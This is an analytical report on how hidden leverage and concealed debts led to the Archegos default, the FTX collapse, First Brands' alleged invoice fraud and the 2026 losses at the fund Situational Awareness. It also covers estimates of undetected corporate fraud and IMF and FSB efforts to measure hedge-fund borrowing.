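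On Thursday evening Archegos told its brokers on a call that it had $120 billion of gross exposure and only $9 to $10 billion of its own money left. Its gross exposure was 12 or 13 times its equity, though the gross figure counts bets on falling prices as well as rising ones. Archegos asked the brokers to hold off while it sold its positions gradually, and they refused. Credit Suisse declared a default the next morning and eventually lost about $5.5 billion.

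### What the bank could have known

Wolf Street's *Archegos Implosion is a Sign of Massive Stock Market Leverage*, a blog post from the following week, blamed secrecy, saying that brokers such as Credit Suisse did not know about the large positions at other brokers until it was too late. The investigators partly confirmed this. The $20 billion that Credit Suisse could see on March 8 was about a sixth of the total that Archegos disclosed on March 25, and the investigators thought it likely that Archegos had deceived the bank about its true positions. The other five-sixths greatly affected how far prices would fall, because the feedback factor depends on everything that has to be sold.

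But the bank's credit-risk department had information that Archegos held the same concentrated positions at other brokers. In February 2021 the department's analyst for Archegos warned superiors that Archegos might be forced to sell if other banks raised their margins too. The investigators fault the department for not insisting on the figures. The department also knew how much money Archegos had, but the team that set Archegos's margins was supposed to know only a rough range, because the bank worried that its traders might exploit the exact number.

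The stronger explanation for Credit Suisse's own loss is that the bank saw enough to act and did not. Initial margin exists to cover a fall in price between a client's default and the sale of the shares. Tencent Music fell 20% in a single day, so a 7.5% margin was too small for shares like these, whatever Archegos was doing at other lenders. The extra $3 billion required under the stricter rules would have covered more than half of the bank's loss. Keeping the $2.4 billion surplus would also have helped, but the two sums can't simply be added together, because Archegos would probably have used the surplus to pay part of the extra margin.

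It is much less clear that Credit Suisse could have prevented the collapse. When the credit-risk department suggested asking for $1 billion more, the business side objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business." Archegos might well have moved to a more lenient broker, or run out of cash sooner.

The report concludes that the staff had "all the information necessary" to appreciate the danger. This is overstated if Archegos was also misleading them about its size. The conclusion also suits the board that commissioned the inquiry, since it blames people who never told the board about Archegos. The limit breaches are harder to dispute, because the bank recorded them at the time.

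Even those breaches would have been a poor guide to when Archegos would fail. It defaulted eight months after the run of breaches began in July 2020. By mid-December, its own money had grown to $9.8 billion, almost five times what it had in April. An employee who predicted in July, and again in October, that Archegos would fail within three months would have been wrong both times.

Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that needed a rescue in 1998, had also spread its borrowing across many lenders. It began that year with well over $100 billion of assets on less than $5 billion of its own money, which is leverage of more than 20 to 1. Each bank saw mainly its own trades with the fund. Most of the fund's positions were bets on small differences between bond prices, so it depended far less than Archegos on a handful of shares. Archegos's brokers refused to wait, but in September 1998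 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought Long-Term Capital's lenders together, and fourteen banks and securities firms put about $3.6 billion into the fund so that it could sell its positions slowly.

### Situational Awareness in July 2026

In July 2026 a large fund with several lenders dealt with its losses differently. Situational Awareness, an American hedge fund founded about two years earlier by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of the AI company OpenAI, bet on companies supplying the artificial intelligence industry. On July 30 the Wall Street Journal article *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reported that the fund had sold most of its shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm, because AI shares had plunged and it needed cash to meet margin calls. Citadel bought only the part of the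 share portfolio that the fund had financed with borrowed money.

It is still unclear what the fund's lenders knew. *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money* (Dina, 2026) reports that the SEC, the American securities regulator, subpoenaed Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America in August for information about the fund's trades and borrowing. The SEC has not accused anyone of wrongdoing. Until it or a court publishes a report like the one on Archegos, most of the evidence will come from journalists' unnamed sources, whose figures do not always agree.

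Noqta, a website relaying a report by the broadcaster CNBC, put the fund's leverage at close to 4 and said that its main holdings fell by 35 to 47% in July. A fund whose leverage stayed at 4 would have lost everything once its holdings fell by 25%. Yet Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had lost 67%, 张 reported in *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉* for a Chinese financial news site.

Both figures could be right if the leverage was lower at the start of the month. Suppose the fund had $200 of assets for every $100 of its own money, a leverage of 2, and the assets lost a third of their value. They would then be worth about $133, leaving the fund $33 after subtracting its $100 of debt. It would have lost 67% of its money, and its leverage would have risen to 4 without any new borrowing. This calculation ignores any bets on falling prices and any sales during the month, but it fits the New York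 Times's account, which Dina relays, that the fund had more than $30 billion at its peak and had borrowed tens of billions more. It fits less well with the $45 billion peak that other outlets reported, because the fund had about $10 billion left at the end of July, and a drop from $45 billion would be a loss of 78%.

Outsiders had even less information beforehand. The fund had to list its American shareholdings every quarter, and *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) reported that they grew from $0.25 billion at the end of 2024 to $13.7 billion in March 2026. These lists don't show how much of the money is borrowed, and they come out about six weeks after the quarter ends. The list for the end of June appeared in August, after the sale. It showed that the fund had bought more shares in the memory-chip makers Micron and SanDisk during the spring and had cut its bets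 against other chip companies, according to 凤凰网's *罕见爆仓，华尔街巨头巨亏1000亿，发生了什么？* (2026). In July, Micron's shares fell 29% and SanDisk's fell 47%.

Syz Group, a Swiss banking group, described the portfolio as "heavily leveraged" in a profile that was online by June 23. The investment bank Jefferies had declined to act as the fund's prime broker because it was concerned about how the fund hedged its bets, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, which relays a Financial Times report from November. The public learned of the refusal only afterwards. Neither warning can be scored as a forecast, because neither gave a date or a probability.

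The fund's 439% gain in the first half of 2026 was another clue. Brown (2026) argued in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning* that skill alone could not explain it. Brown assumed a very good AI portfolio that beats cash by 40% a year on average, with a volatility of 50%. Such a portfolio grows fastest at a leverage of 0.40/0.50² = 1.6, according to a formula John Kelly derived in 1956. At that leverage, a half-year gain of 439% should happen less than once a century.

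Extending Brown's calculation gives the chance of a gain that large in half a year as about 0.4% with leverage of 1.6, about 1.5% with leverage of 2, and about 9% with leverage of 4. An investor could therefore have treated the gain as strong evidence of heavy borrowing, although a manager who happened to pick the shares that rose most could have achieved it with less. But Brown's column appeared on August 3, after the sale.

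No wider crisis followed. The shares in the fund's portfolio rose on news of the sale. Sosnick (2026), in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*, attributed the rise to relief that a forced seller had left the market. Citadel paid at least 10% less than the market price. *Hedge fund of the year* (2026), an award announcement in the trade magazine Risk.net, reports that Citadel later unwound the positions at a profit. Brown saw no contagion and suggested that the banks had learned from Archegos.

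The fund's lower leverage may be a simpler explanation. The portfolio that Citadel took over was worth about $16 billion, so a 10% discount cost the fund roughly $1.6 billion, which it could afford. A 10% discount on Archegos's $120 billion of gross exposure would have been $12 billion, more than the money it had left.

The losses reached at least one other large firm, the trading firm Jane Street, which had invested in the fund and lost about $15 billion in July. Only part of this came from Situational Awareness, according to 华尔街见闻's *“AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！*, because the firm also lost money on Asian shares unrelated to AI. It could absorb the loss, since its trading revenue over the previous year still exceeded $40 billion. In September, Hedgeweek's *Fed and BoE tighten scrutiny of banks’ trading-firm exposures* reported that the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England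 had nevertheless begun to look more closely at banks' dealings with big trading firms.

### Why near-misses matter

Situational Awareness lost two-thirds of its money in a month and had to sell most of its shares within about a day and a half. But it did not go bankrupt, and its lenders have reported no losses like those from Archegos. Thanks to earlier gains, the fund was still up about 80% for the year. By November, Aschenbrenner was discussing a relaunch, possibly with borrowed money again, and the fund was looking for a chief risk officer.

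A forecaster who had given the fund a 10% chance of failing in 2026 would therefore be hard to grade. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81 if July counts as a failure and 0.01 if it does not. Historical counts also depend on how failure is defined. In August 2026 the Chinese news service 智通财经 published a ranking of the largest trading losses ever, which put Situational Awareness first at about $35 billion and listed Archegos at $12.5 billion. A list of hedge fund bankruptcies would leave out Situational Awareness.

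Leaving out near-misses can make a base rate misleading even when the count of collapses is accurate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 funds cannot meet their margin calls in a typical year (the figures are invented). Seven find a buyer like Citadel and three collapse, so the base rate of collapse is 0.3%. In a general panic, most potential buyers are short of cash themselves, and perhaps only one of the ten funds finds a buyer. Nine then collapse, three times the usual number, although the funds are no more fragile than before. A forecaster who had also counted the seven rescued funds could have anticipated this increase.

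Treating every near-miss as a collapse would also be a mistake. Some funds survive a crisis because they borrowed less or their lenders demanded enough margin, but it is hard to tell these safer funds from the lucky ones. Many near-misses are also never recorded, since a small fund can sell its holdings without anyone writing about it.

Lenders do not always learn from a smaller loss. In March 2020 Credit Suisse lost $214 million when another hedge fund, Malachite Capital Management, defaulted. Like Archegos, Malachite had exceeded its risk limits, and its margin had not adjusted as its positions changed. The same analyst covered both clients. The bank investigated and set up a committee to catch the next case early. That committee discussed Archegos in September 2020 but set no deadline.

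### The limits of inquiries after a failure

Credit Suisse's board paid for a three-month investigation, with more than 80 interviews and 10 million documents, because the bank had lost $5.5 billion. No bank investigates a client this way if it breaks its limits for eight months and then pays in full. Archegos was one of several clients on the bank's lists of limit-breakers in 2020, and the report does not cover what happened to the others. If, say, 19 other clients broke their limits for as long and none defaulted, the default rate after a long breach would be 5%. That would still justify asking for more margin, but it would make the staff's complacency easier to understand. The staff had also come to distrust one of the bank's two main risk measures, for all clients, after the bank changed how it was calculated.

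Knowing the outcome also changes how people describe what they knew beforehand. After Situational Awareness sold its shares, the financial writer Ghose said that the risk of margin calls on its portfolio "was well known." Syz Group's profile shows that the borrowing, at least, was known in June. But many people can know that a fund might face margin calls while very few expect it to happen in July, and nobody can tell the two groups apart using memories collected in August.

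Documents written before the collapse are better evidence, and the Archegos report quotes many of them. In February 2021 an analyst worried that other banks' margin calls might force Archegos to sell, and was proved right within weeks. To judge how much weight the bank should have given that worry, one would need to see what the same analyst wrote about every other hedge fund on the list, including those that never defaulted.

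## Investigations of debts hidden between related firms

Archegos's lenders were independent of it, so each had a reason to demand its money back, but a lender with the same owner as the borrower may never do so. Accountants use the term "related parties" for firms or people under common control or close influence, who may deal with each other on terms that outsiders would not accept. Loans between related parties are common and mostly harmless, but at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that failed in November 2022, they hid a shortfall of about $8 billion.

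### How two firms can both look sound

Suppose an exchange holds 100 in customers' money. It keeps 40 in cash and lends 60 to a trading firm with the same owner. The trading firm spends the 60 on investments and continues to list them at that price after their value falls to 20. The exchange's accounts show assets of 100 against the 100 it owes customers, and the trading firm's accounts show assets of 60 against a debt of 60. Combining the accounts cancels the loan, because one firm in the group owes it to the other. The group then has 40 in cash and investments worth 20 to repay customers who are owed 100.

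An unrelated lender would probably have checked the investments and then called in the loan or written it down. The shared owner wants to avoid both steps because either would expose the loss. An outsider needs both firms' accounts and an accurate valuation of the investments to find the loss.

The trading firm can also pledge collateral that its own group issued. The exchange can then describe the loan as secured, although the collateral has value only while people trust the exchange. FTX and its sister firm, Alameda Research, did all of this.

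### How Alameda borrowed from FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang founded Alameda, a crypto trading firm, in 2017. Bankman-Fried owned 90% of it and Wang owned 10%. They launched FTX in May 2019, with Bankman-Fried as majority owner. Caroline Ellison later ran Alameda day to day, but Bankman-Fried still made its major decisions.

Most of the detail comes from lawsuits that American regulators filed within six weeks of the collapse, including the SEC's *Complaint* (2022) against Bankman-Fried and the *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) from the CFTC, which oversees futures markets. A complaint gives only one side of a case, and the CFTC based several of its claims on "information and belief". But Ellison and Wang soon agreed to judgments in a parallel SEC case, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried in 2023. Quartz reported that he received a 25-year prison sentence.

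Customers' money reached Alameda in two ways. The first was by bank transfer. FTX opened without bank accounts of its own for deposits, so customers wired their dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled. Some of these were in the name of a subsidiary called North Dimension, whose website did not mention Alameda. Alameda's staff credited the customers on FTX's ledger, so customers saw the right balance, but Alameda kept the dollars and spent them. FTX opened its own deposit accounts in about August 2020 but never moved the earlier deposits into them.

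The second way was through FTX's software, which gave Alameda three privileges that no other customer had:

- **A negative balance.** From 2019, Bankman-Fried had engineers write code that let Alameda's account fall below zero without enough collateral to cover the debt. Alameda could also withdraw what it borrowed.
- **A huge credit limit.** Bankman-Fried had the engineers raise the limit several times. The CFTC put it at "many tens of billions of dollars", and Wang testified at the trial that it had reached about $65 billion. By FTX's own account, its platforms held only about $15 billion of assets in 2021, so the limit restrained nothing.
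- **An exemption from automatic liquidation.** FTX told the CFTC that its system recalculated each customer's margin every 30 seconds and sold the assets of anyone who fell short. From about May 2020 the system left Alameda alone.

Alameda's debt to FTX could grow without triggering margin calls or forced sales. These can start a spiral of falling prices, but they also limit how much a borrower can lose and alert others that the borrower is in trouble.

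FTX recorded the dollars in Alameda's bank accounts, which Alameda owed to FTX, under the label "fiat@ftx.com", which looked like one of FTX's own accounts. By mid-2022 the debt had reached about $8 billion, more than FTX's total revenue since it opened. FTX then moved the debt to a customer account without Alameda's name, which Bankman-Fried later called "our Korean friend's account". The SEC says the move was meant to avoid interest charges, while the CFTC says it was made at least partly for fear that someone would discover the debt.

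Alameda had also borrowed from outside lenders, at times as much as $10 billion. When crypto prices crashed in May 2022, many lenders asked for their money back. Alameda did not have enough, so it repaid them with billions of dollars of FTX customers' money. This moved the risk from professional lenders to customers who did not know they were lending. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2022) against Ellison and Wang, Ellison then hid the new debt in the balance sheets that Alameda gave to lenders.

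### Collateral that the group had issued

FTX created 350 million tokens called FTT in the spring of 2019. Owners of FTT paid lower trading fees, and FTX spent a third of its trading revenue to buy back and destroy tokens, which helped support the price. FTX sold about 73 million tokens in advance for roughly $10 million, and Alameda received another 175 million for free. FTT was due to start trading at $1 and reached about $85 in September 2021, when Alameda's tokens would have had a paper value of almost $15 billion.

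Alameda valued its FTT at the market price and used it to secure loans from FTX and from outside lenders. That price was misleading because selling a large holding would have pushed it down. For example, a firm might have $60 million of ordinary assets, $80 million of debts and 40 million tokens of its own making, quoted at $1 each. At that price, its assets exceed its debts by $20 million. But if few people trade the token and its price halves with every 10 million sold, the first 10 million fetch about $7.2 million, the next 10 million about $3.6 million, and all 40 million about $13.5 million. The firm would then be about $6.5 million short of what it owes.

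| $ million | Tokens at the quoted price | Tokens at what a full sale would fetch | The same sale after the price has already fallen 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 40 | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| Other assets | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Debts | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Equity | 20 | −6.5 | −17.3 |

The firm has leverage of 5 if its tokens are valued at the quoted price, but it is insolvent if they are valued at what they would fetch in a sale. The last column is the most realistic for a lender, because the token is likely to fall when people lose faith in the firm that issued it, which is when the lender would have to sell (bankers call this wrong-way risk).

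The price of a thinly traded token is also cheap to prop up. If buying moves the price as much as selling does, the firm in the example could raise the price of its own tokens by 10% by buying about $1.4 million of them. This would add $4 million to the quoted value of the 40 million it already holds. A lender who advances half the quoted value would lend it another $2 million, more than the purchases cost. The SEC alleges that Alameda bought FTT to hold up its price in 2019 and again in 2021.

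Alameda's balance sheet for June 30, 2022, listed $14.6 billion of assets. Two entries for FTT made up $5.8 billion, or 40%, the same share as in the example. All the FTT in circulation was worth only about $5.1 billion in early November, according to figures cited in *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024), an inquiry for the bankruptcy court. Alameda could not have sold its holding at close to the listed price.

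In October 2022 Bankman-Fried explained on Twitter that a large position in a thinly traded token can have a "current price" well above its "fair price". Yet the CFTC alleges that he had earlier told an FTX executive he was not worried about Alameda's debt because Alameda held enough FTT to cover it.

### From the leak to the bankruptcy

On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk published an article about the leaked balance sheet. FTX filed for bankruptcy nine days later.

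| Date | In public | Inside FTX and Alameda |
|---|---|---|
| November 2 | CoinDesk reported how much of Alameda's wealth was FTT | Alameda owed FTX billions of dollars that the balance sheet did not properly show |
| November 6 | Changpeng Zhao, head of the rival exchange Binance, said it would sell its FTT. Ellison offered to buy it all at $22 a token. | Alameda began selling investments to raise money for buying FTT |
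| November 7 | Bankman-Fried tweeted that "FTX is fine" | By late that day, executives knew FTX could not repay all its customers |
| November 8 | FTX stopped withdrawals and Binance agreed provisionally to buy it. FTT fell to about $4. | Traders were still trying to raise cash from Alameda's assets |
| November 9 | Binance pulled out | Ellison told Alameda's staff that it had used customers' money, and most of them resigned |
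| November 10 | FTX halted trading, and Bankman-Fried said that Alameda was closing | Executives pressed Bankman-Fried to file for bankruptcy |
| November 11 | FTX and more than 100 related companies filed for bankruptcy | Bankman-Fried gave up control |

Binance owned FTT worth more than $500 million, which it had received when FTX bought back Binance's stake. Zhao expected the sale to take months, but the announcement alone set off a run on FTX. By Bankman-Fried's count, customers withdrew $6 billion in the 72 hours before the morning of November 8.

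Bankman-Fried publicly presented FTX's trouble as a run on a sound firm, like the one in Diamond and Dybvig's model, but according to the CFTC, the executives privately admitted that the customers' money was gone. An outsider reading his tweets on November 7 could not have told whether FTX was sound, since the head of a sound exchange would have posted much the same thing.

The timing of FTX's failure in November 2022 depended largely on the leak of Alameda's balance sheet and a rival exchange's decision to sell its holdings of FTX's token. Alameda already owed FTX billions in June, when bitcoin and other coins had crashed and several crypto firms were failing, so even someone who knew about the debt might have expected a collapse that summer. Bankman-Fried considered closing Alameda in September but wrote that "we can't really shut it down", given how much it was doing.

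### What reassured outsiders

Outsiders had three main reasons to trust FTX: its well-known investors, its audited accounts and its survival of the crash of mid-2022. Such facts are strong evidence that a firm is sound only if they are much more common among sound firms than unsound ones. Suppose an observer puts the chance that an exchange is misusing deposits at 10%, though a real forecaster might start from how often crypto exchanges close. If sound exchanges are twice as likely as unsound ones to have well-known investors, learning that this exchange has them should cut the chance to about 5%.

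Famous investors deserved even less weight if they had checked little for themselves. FTX raised more than $1.8 billion, including about $1.1 billion from some 90 investors in the United States. But it gave its investors audited accounts that left out Alameda's credit line, and Bankman-Fried told them that Alameda got no special treatment, so those who relied on this false information were not checking FTX independently of one another. One investor put in $30 million after hearing from Bankman-Fried that FTX held no FTT.

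The audit of FTX should have been stronger evidence, because auditors can ask for bank statements and contracts, but an audit of an exchange is poor evidence about a sister firm that owes it money. Anyone who knew that one person controlled both firms should have wanted an audit of both together. The executive who took over FTX in the bankruptcy expressed "substantial concern" about its audited accounts.

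FTX's survival of the crash was very weak evidence that it was sound, because an exchange could survive either by keeping its customers' money safe or, as FTX did, by letting Alameda spend it. FTX also supported struggling firms, for example with a $250 million credit line for the crypto lender BlockFi. Many people took this as a sign of strength, but the CFTC alleges that Bankman-Fried was making acquisitions partly to find capital to cover the shortfall. A sceptic might have asked how Alameda had escaped the losses of firms that traded the same assets.

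If each reassurance halved the odds that FTX was unsound, three independent ones would lower the observer's estimate from 10% to about 1.4%, but three that relied on the same misleading accounts would lower it only to about 5%. Even an observer who allowed for this dependence would have thought FTX was probably sound.

### Which warning signs were public

Ellison had said publicly before the leak, in an August 2022 interview, that Bankman-Fried owned most of both firms. FTX had disclosed in its own publications that it had issued FTT, that half the tokens were "company tokens" and that customers could use FTT as collateral. A 2019 lawsuit in a California court accused FTX and several senior employees of market manipulation. These facts showed that FTX had a conflict of interest and a token whose price it could influence.

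Many healthy exchanges would have shown the same warning signs. Exchange tokens were common. Binance's also gave discounts on fees and had a buyback programme, and Binance did not collapse. A forecaster who treated a self-issued token as a sign of imminent failure would have had at least one false alarm for each correct prediction.

Outsiders, including the Metaculus forecasters who estimated the risk of an FTX default, did not know the most telling facts: the negative balance, the credit limit, the exemption from liquidation and the $8 billion debt. Lenders had more information because they received quarterly balance sheets from Alameda. Any lender whose copy listed the FTT could have compared it with the amount in circulation months before CoinDesk did.

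Some employees noticed problems, and FTX paid them to settle their complaints. Cleary reports that lawyers for the bankrupt company found settlements with seven people worth more than $25 million. An executive at FTX's American branch, who warned that the group was misleading regulators and investors, settled for more than $16 million. A lawyer who had worked at Alameda for less than three months lost the job after raising concerns about customers' money and received $2 million. The bankrupt company's lawyers concluded that FTX had not properly investigated the complaints.

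Knowing part of the secret did not enable FTX's general counsel, Can Sun, to foresee the collapse. He learned in August or September 2022 that Alameda was exempt from liquidation. He testified that he did not realise the exemption let Alameda withdraw customers' money until a colleague told him on November 7, the day before FTX halted withdrawals.

### First Brands

First Brands, an American supplier of car parts such as brakes and wipers, had about $5 billion of annual sales but only $12 million in its corporate bank accounts when it collapsed in September 2025. Its debts were also hard to see, although it relied on far more ordinary kinds of finance than FTX did.

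A supplier may wait months for its customers to pay, so it often sells its unpaid invoices to a financier at a discount, which is called factoring. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *First Brands* (2026) explains that the supplier does not have to list the deal as debt if the financier accepts the risk that the customer will not pay and the deal meets certain other criteria. This is reasonable if the invoice is real and the supplier sells it only once. But if the supplier sells the same $10 million invoice to two financiers for $9 million each, it receives $18 million, and the financiers expect a total of $20 million from a customer who will pay only $10 million. The $10 million shortfall is effectively a debt, but it does not have to appear on any balance sheet.

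According to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *First Brands After Conversion* (2026), the first court filings described about $6.1 billion of debt on First Brands' balance sheet. They also described $2.3 billion of borrowing through special-purpose entities (separate companies set up to hold particular assets), about $2.3 billion of exposure to factoring, and $800 million of financing for payments to suppliers. These categories overlapped, so adding them up would not have given the true debt.

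American prosecutors accuse the founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward of selling invoices that were fake, inflated or already pledged elsewhere. *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* (2026), a summary of the indictment by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, also describes a set of companies that Patrick James owned outside the group. The alleged scheme worked as follows:

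1. One of James's companies borrowed money from a lender to buy stock from First Brands.
2. It pledged that stock to the lender as security, although First Brands had already pledged the same stock to its main lenders.
3. The loan passed through another outside company and into First Brands' accounts, where it looked like payments from customers.

If the allegations are true, First Brands' main lenders mistook new borrowing for income. Alameda's lenders saw at least some of the FTX customers' money listed as a loan, but they did not see who had lent it.

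The bankruptcy case produced evidence beyond the indictment. The day after the filing, the executive in charge of restructuring told the court that directors were investigating whether First Brands had sold invoices more than once, according to GTR's *First Brands faces investigation into double financing of receivables, inventory*. Raistone, a financier trying to recover its money as a creditor, alleged that the company had collected about $1.9 billion on invoices it had already sold and had not passed the money on, according to Octus' *Factoring Creditor Raistone Capital Seeks Examiner Appointment in First Brands Bankruptcy*. In April 2026 a court-appointed examiner found evidence of "widespread fraud" against such financiers, according to GTR's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes “critical” to First Brands alleged fraud*.

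The examiner's findings also weaken the case for trusting audits. First Brands chose its auditor so that it could "do what we want", according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Report Details First Brands Accounting, Audits* (2026), and it paid bonuses to employees who booked adjustments that inflated its profit margins. The examiner wanted to investigate the auditor's work further, but the inquiry had a budget of $7 million and a request for more money failed.

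No court had ruled on the brothers' guilt by early September 2026. They pleaded not guilty in February, and Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Founder James Pleads Not Guilty to Fraud* (2026) gave a trial date of July 13, but Nelson Mullins still described the case as pending on September 3. One former executive, Peter Brumbergs, pleaded guilty in January and is cooperating with prosecutors. Parlato's *WHO REALLY KILLED FIRST BRANDS Pt 5* (2026), part of a series in the newspaper Artvoice, reported that two executives had confessed by late June. On August 24 the bankruptcy judge rejected the company's plan for repaying creditors, and on September 1 he moved the remaining cases into Chapter 7, the American procedure for liquidating a company.

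The alleged fraud at First Brands began in about 2018 and lasted about seven years, twice as long as FTX existed. FTX's customers could demand their money at any moment, so it failed within days of losing their trust. First Brands failed in 2025, when it tried to refinance its debts or sell itself and could not supply the financial information that lenders and buyers wanted. To predict when either company would fail, an outsider who suspected it would have needed to know when its debts could fall due as well as how large they were.

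### How much fraud stays hidden

The hidden debts at FTX and First Brands came to light because the companies ran out of money. Frauds at companies that keep paying their bills may never come to light, so a count of known cases is too low. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated how many frauds go undetected, using the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors and faced much closer scrutiny from others as well. Frauds they had already begun were therefore more likely to be discovered than similar frauds at other companies.

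Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators found fraud at 6% of Andersen's former clients and at 2% of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups and the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposed all of theirs, the true rate is 6% in both groups, and normal scrutiny catches only a third of frauds.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales concluded that about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. They estimated that 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a margin of error from 7% to 14%. The result depends on the two assumptions in the example. If the new scrutiny missed some frauds, the hidden share is larger, which is why the three economists call their estimate a lower bound. The hidden share is smaller if Andersen's clients were already more dishonest than other companies. With the invented figures, if the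 true rate at the other companies were 4%, normal scrutiny would catch half of their frauds.

The estimate doesn't apply directly to FTX or First Brands, because neither was a public company. Most securities frauds are also much less serious than spending customers' deposits. A company that exaggerates its profits for a year may be in no danger of collapse.

A forecaster can easily misuse the 10% figure by combining it with a collapse rate taken only from known frauds. Suppose that 10 companies in 100 are committing fraud, that outsiders learn of about 3, and that 1 of those 3 has collapsed but none of the hidden 7 has. Known frauds occur at 3% of companies and a third of them end in collapse, so the chance that a company collapses through fraud is 1%. All frauds, including the hidden ones, occur at 10% of companies and a tenth of them end in collapse, which also gives 1%. But a forecaster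 who multiplies the 10% from Dyck, Morse and Zingales by the one-third from famous scandals will get 3.3%, more than three times the correct figure.

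## What supervisors can and cannot see

Investigators got the internal records of FTX and of Archegos's lenders only after the collapses. Supervisors can demand some of the same information while firms are still in business. In the United States, managers of large hedge funds file a confidential report with the SEC, called Form PF, on their funds' borrowing, lenders and derivatives (contracts, such as swaps, whose value depends on another asset). In 2023 the SEC added a requirement that they report within 72 hours if a fund loses 20% of its value in ten business days. Since November 2021, more than seven months after Archegos defaulted, dealers have had to report every swap on a single company's shares to databases that regulators can search. The public gets only anonymous versions of those records.

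Supervisors therefore know much more than journalists or amateur forecasters. But most of these reports cover only one country's managers, one bank's clients or one kind of contract, and a single fund can operate across many countries, banks and kinds of contract.

### What the IMF counted

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) assembled data on more than 25,000 hedge funds in 78 countries, going back to 1990, for a chapter of its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026). The funds' gross assets, which include those bought with borrowed money, grew from $3.9 trillion in 2013 to $12.6 trillion in early 2026. In the Axios article *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks*, Peck (2026) calculated from the IMF's data that $7.7 trillion of the 2026 total, or 61%, was borrowed.

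The hedge funds held about $4.9 trillion of investors' own money, and their average leverage was about 2.6. Their assets plus the face value of their derivatives came to $42.2 trillion, or 8.6 times investors' money. Reuters' *IMF says hedge funds’ market footprint growing, merits closer scrutiny* (2026) reports that the IMF still considers the funds "inherently opaque".

Average leverage also hides the funds most likely to fail. If, hypothetically, a tenth of the investors' money were in funds with leverage of 10, those funds would hold $4.9 trillion of assets, and the other funds' leverage would average only about 1.7.

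Hedge funds increasingly own the same shares, and the overlap among the largest funds has grown since 2022. In periods of stress, the shares most exposed to these crowded positions fell about four percentage points further than the least exposed (Nordqvist, 2026, *Crowded hedge fund trades can deepen market falls, IMF research finds*). The gap was wider where the funds had also borrowed heavily. This fits the theory of fire sales, but it doesn't prove that the funds caused the deeper falls, because hedge funds may prefer shares whose prices swing more.

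The funds have also increased their share of the market for US government bonds, known as Treasuries, from about 4% in 2022 to 9% in 2025, largely through highly leveraged trades. Peck notes that hedge funds unwinding such trades in 2020 contributed to turmoil that ended with a rescue by the Federal Reserve.

### Why gross and net totals both mislead

Gross exposure is the total of all a fund's positions, even those that offset one another. Net exposure is the fund's bets on rising prices minus its bets on falling ones. The table compares three invented funds.

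| Positions | Gross | Net | A bad month | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of shares | 100 | 100 | The shares fall 10% | 10 |
| 100 of Treasuries, and 100 of bets against the same Treasuries | 200 | 0 | Treasuries fall 10% | 0 |
| 100 of AI shares, and 100 of bets against other chip shares | 200 | 0 | AI shares fall 20%, the others 5% | 15 |

The Treasury fund has twice the gross exposure of the fund that only bought shares, yet it loses nothing when prices fall. A gross total greatly overstates the risk of funds like this. Like the Treasury fund, the AI fund has a net exposure of zero, but it loses the most because its two groups of shares don't move together.

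Even the Treasury fund can get into trouble if its lenders change their terms. Its strategy, the basis trade, tries to profit from small differences between the prices of a bond and a futures contract (an agreement to deliver the bond later at a fixed price). Suppose the fund has $5 of its own money. It buys $100 of Treasuries with $2 of that and a $98 loan secured on the bonds, called a repo. It then sells futures on the same amount of Treasuries and deposits its other $3 as margin.

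If the repo lender now wants the fund to put up 6 for every 100 of bonds instead of 2, the fund needs 9 of its own money in total to hold each 100 of bonds. It has only 5, which is enough for about 56 of bonds, so it has to sell the other 44 even though no price has moved and its net exposure was zero throughout.

Nobody measures the basis trade directly. The IMF estimates it at roughly $1 trillion, based on hedge funds' short positions in Treasury futures and the volume of certain repo loans, but funds also short futures and take out repo loans for other reasons.

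Large leveraged trades can also shrink quietly. *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升* (后, 2026) reported that hedge funds had recently unwound part of their repo borrowing against American and euro-area government bonds without obvious strain in the repo market. The IMF thought enough leverage remained for a disorderly sale.

### Why the data stay in pieces

In July 2025 a task force of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) planned to report by mid-2026 on the obstacles to measuring leveraged bets on government bonds. It missed that deadline because of some of those obstacles. *The Financial Stability Board Is Preparing a Consultation* (2026), an article on the industry site HedgeCo, lists inconsistent definitions, poor data, and laws that restrict what regulators may collect and share with other countries. The FSB was preparing to ask for public comments instead, which would push the work into 2027.

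The FSB estimates that hedge funds have borrowed almost $3 trillion through repos, about a quarter of their assets. A fund may hold its positions through a company in the Cayman Islands and borrow from several prime brokers, so neither a bank nor a supervisor sees the total. Ireland's central bank warned in 2026 that it could not reliably identify which Irish hedge funds were doing the basis trade, according to Hedgeweek's *Global regulators target hedge fund leverage in sovereign bond markets*. The FSB's planned study of private credit (lending by funds instead of banks) will have to wait until at least 2027.

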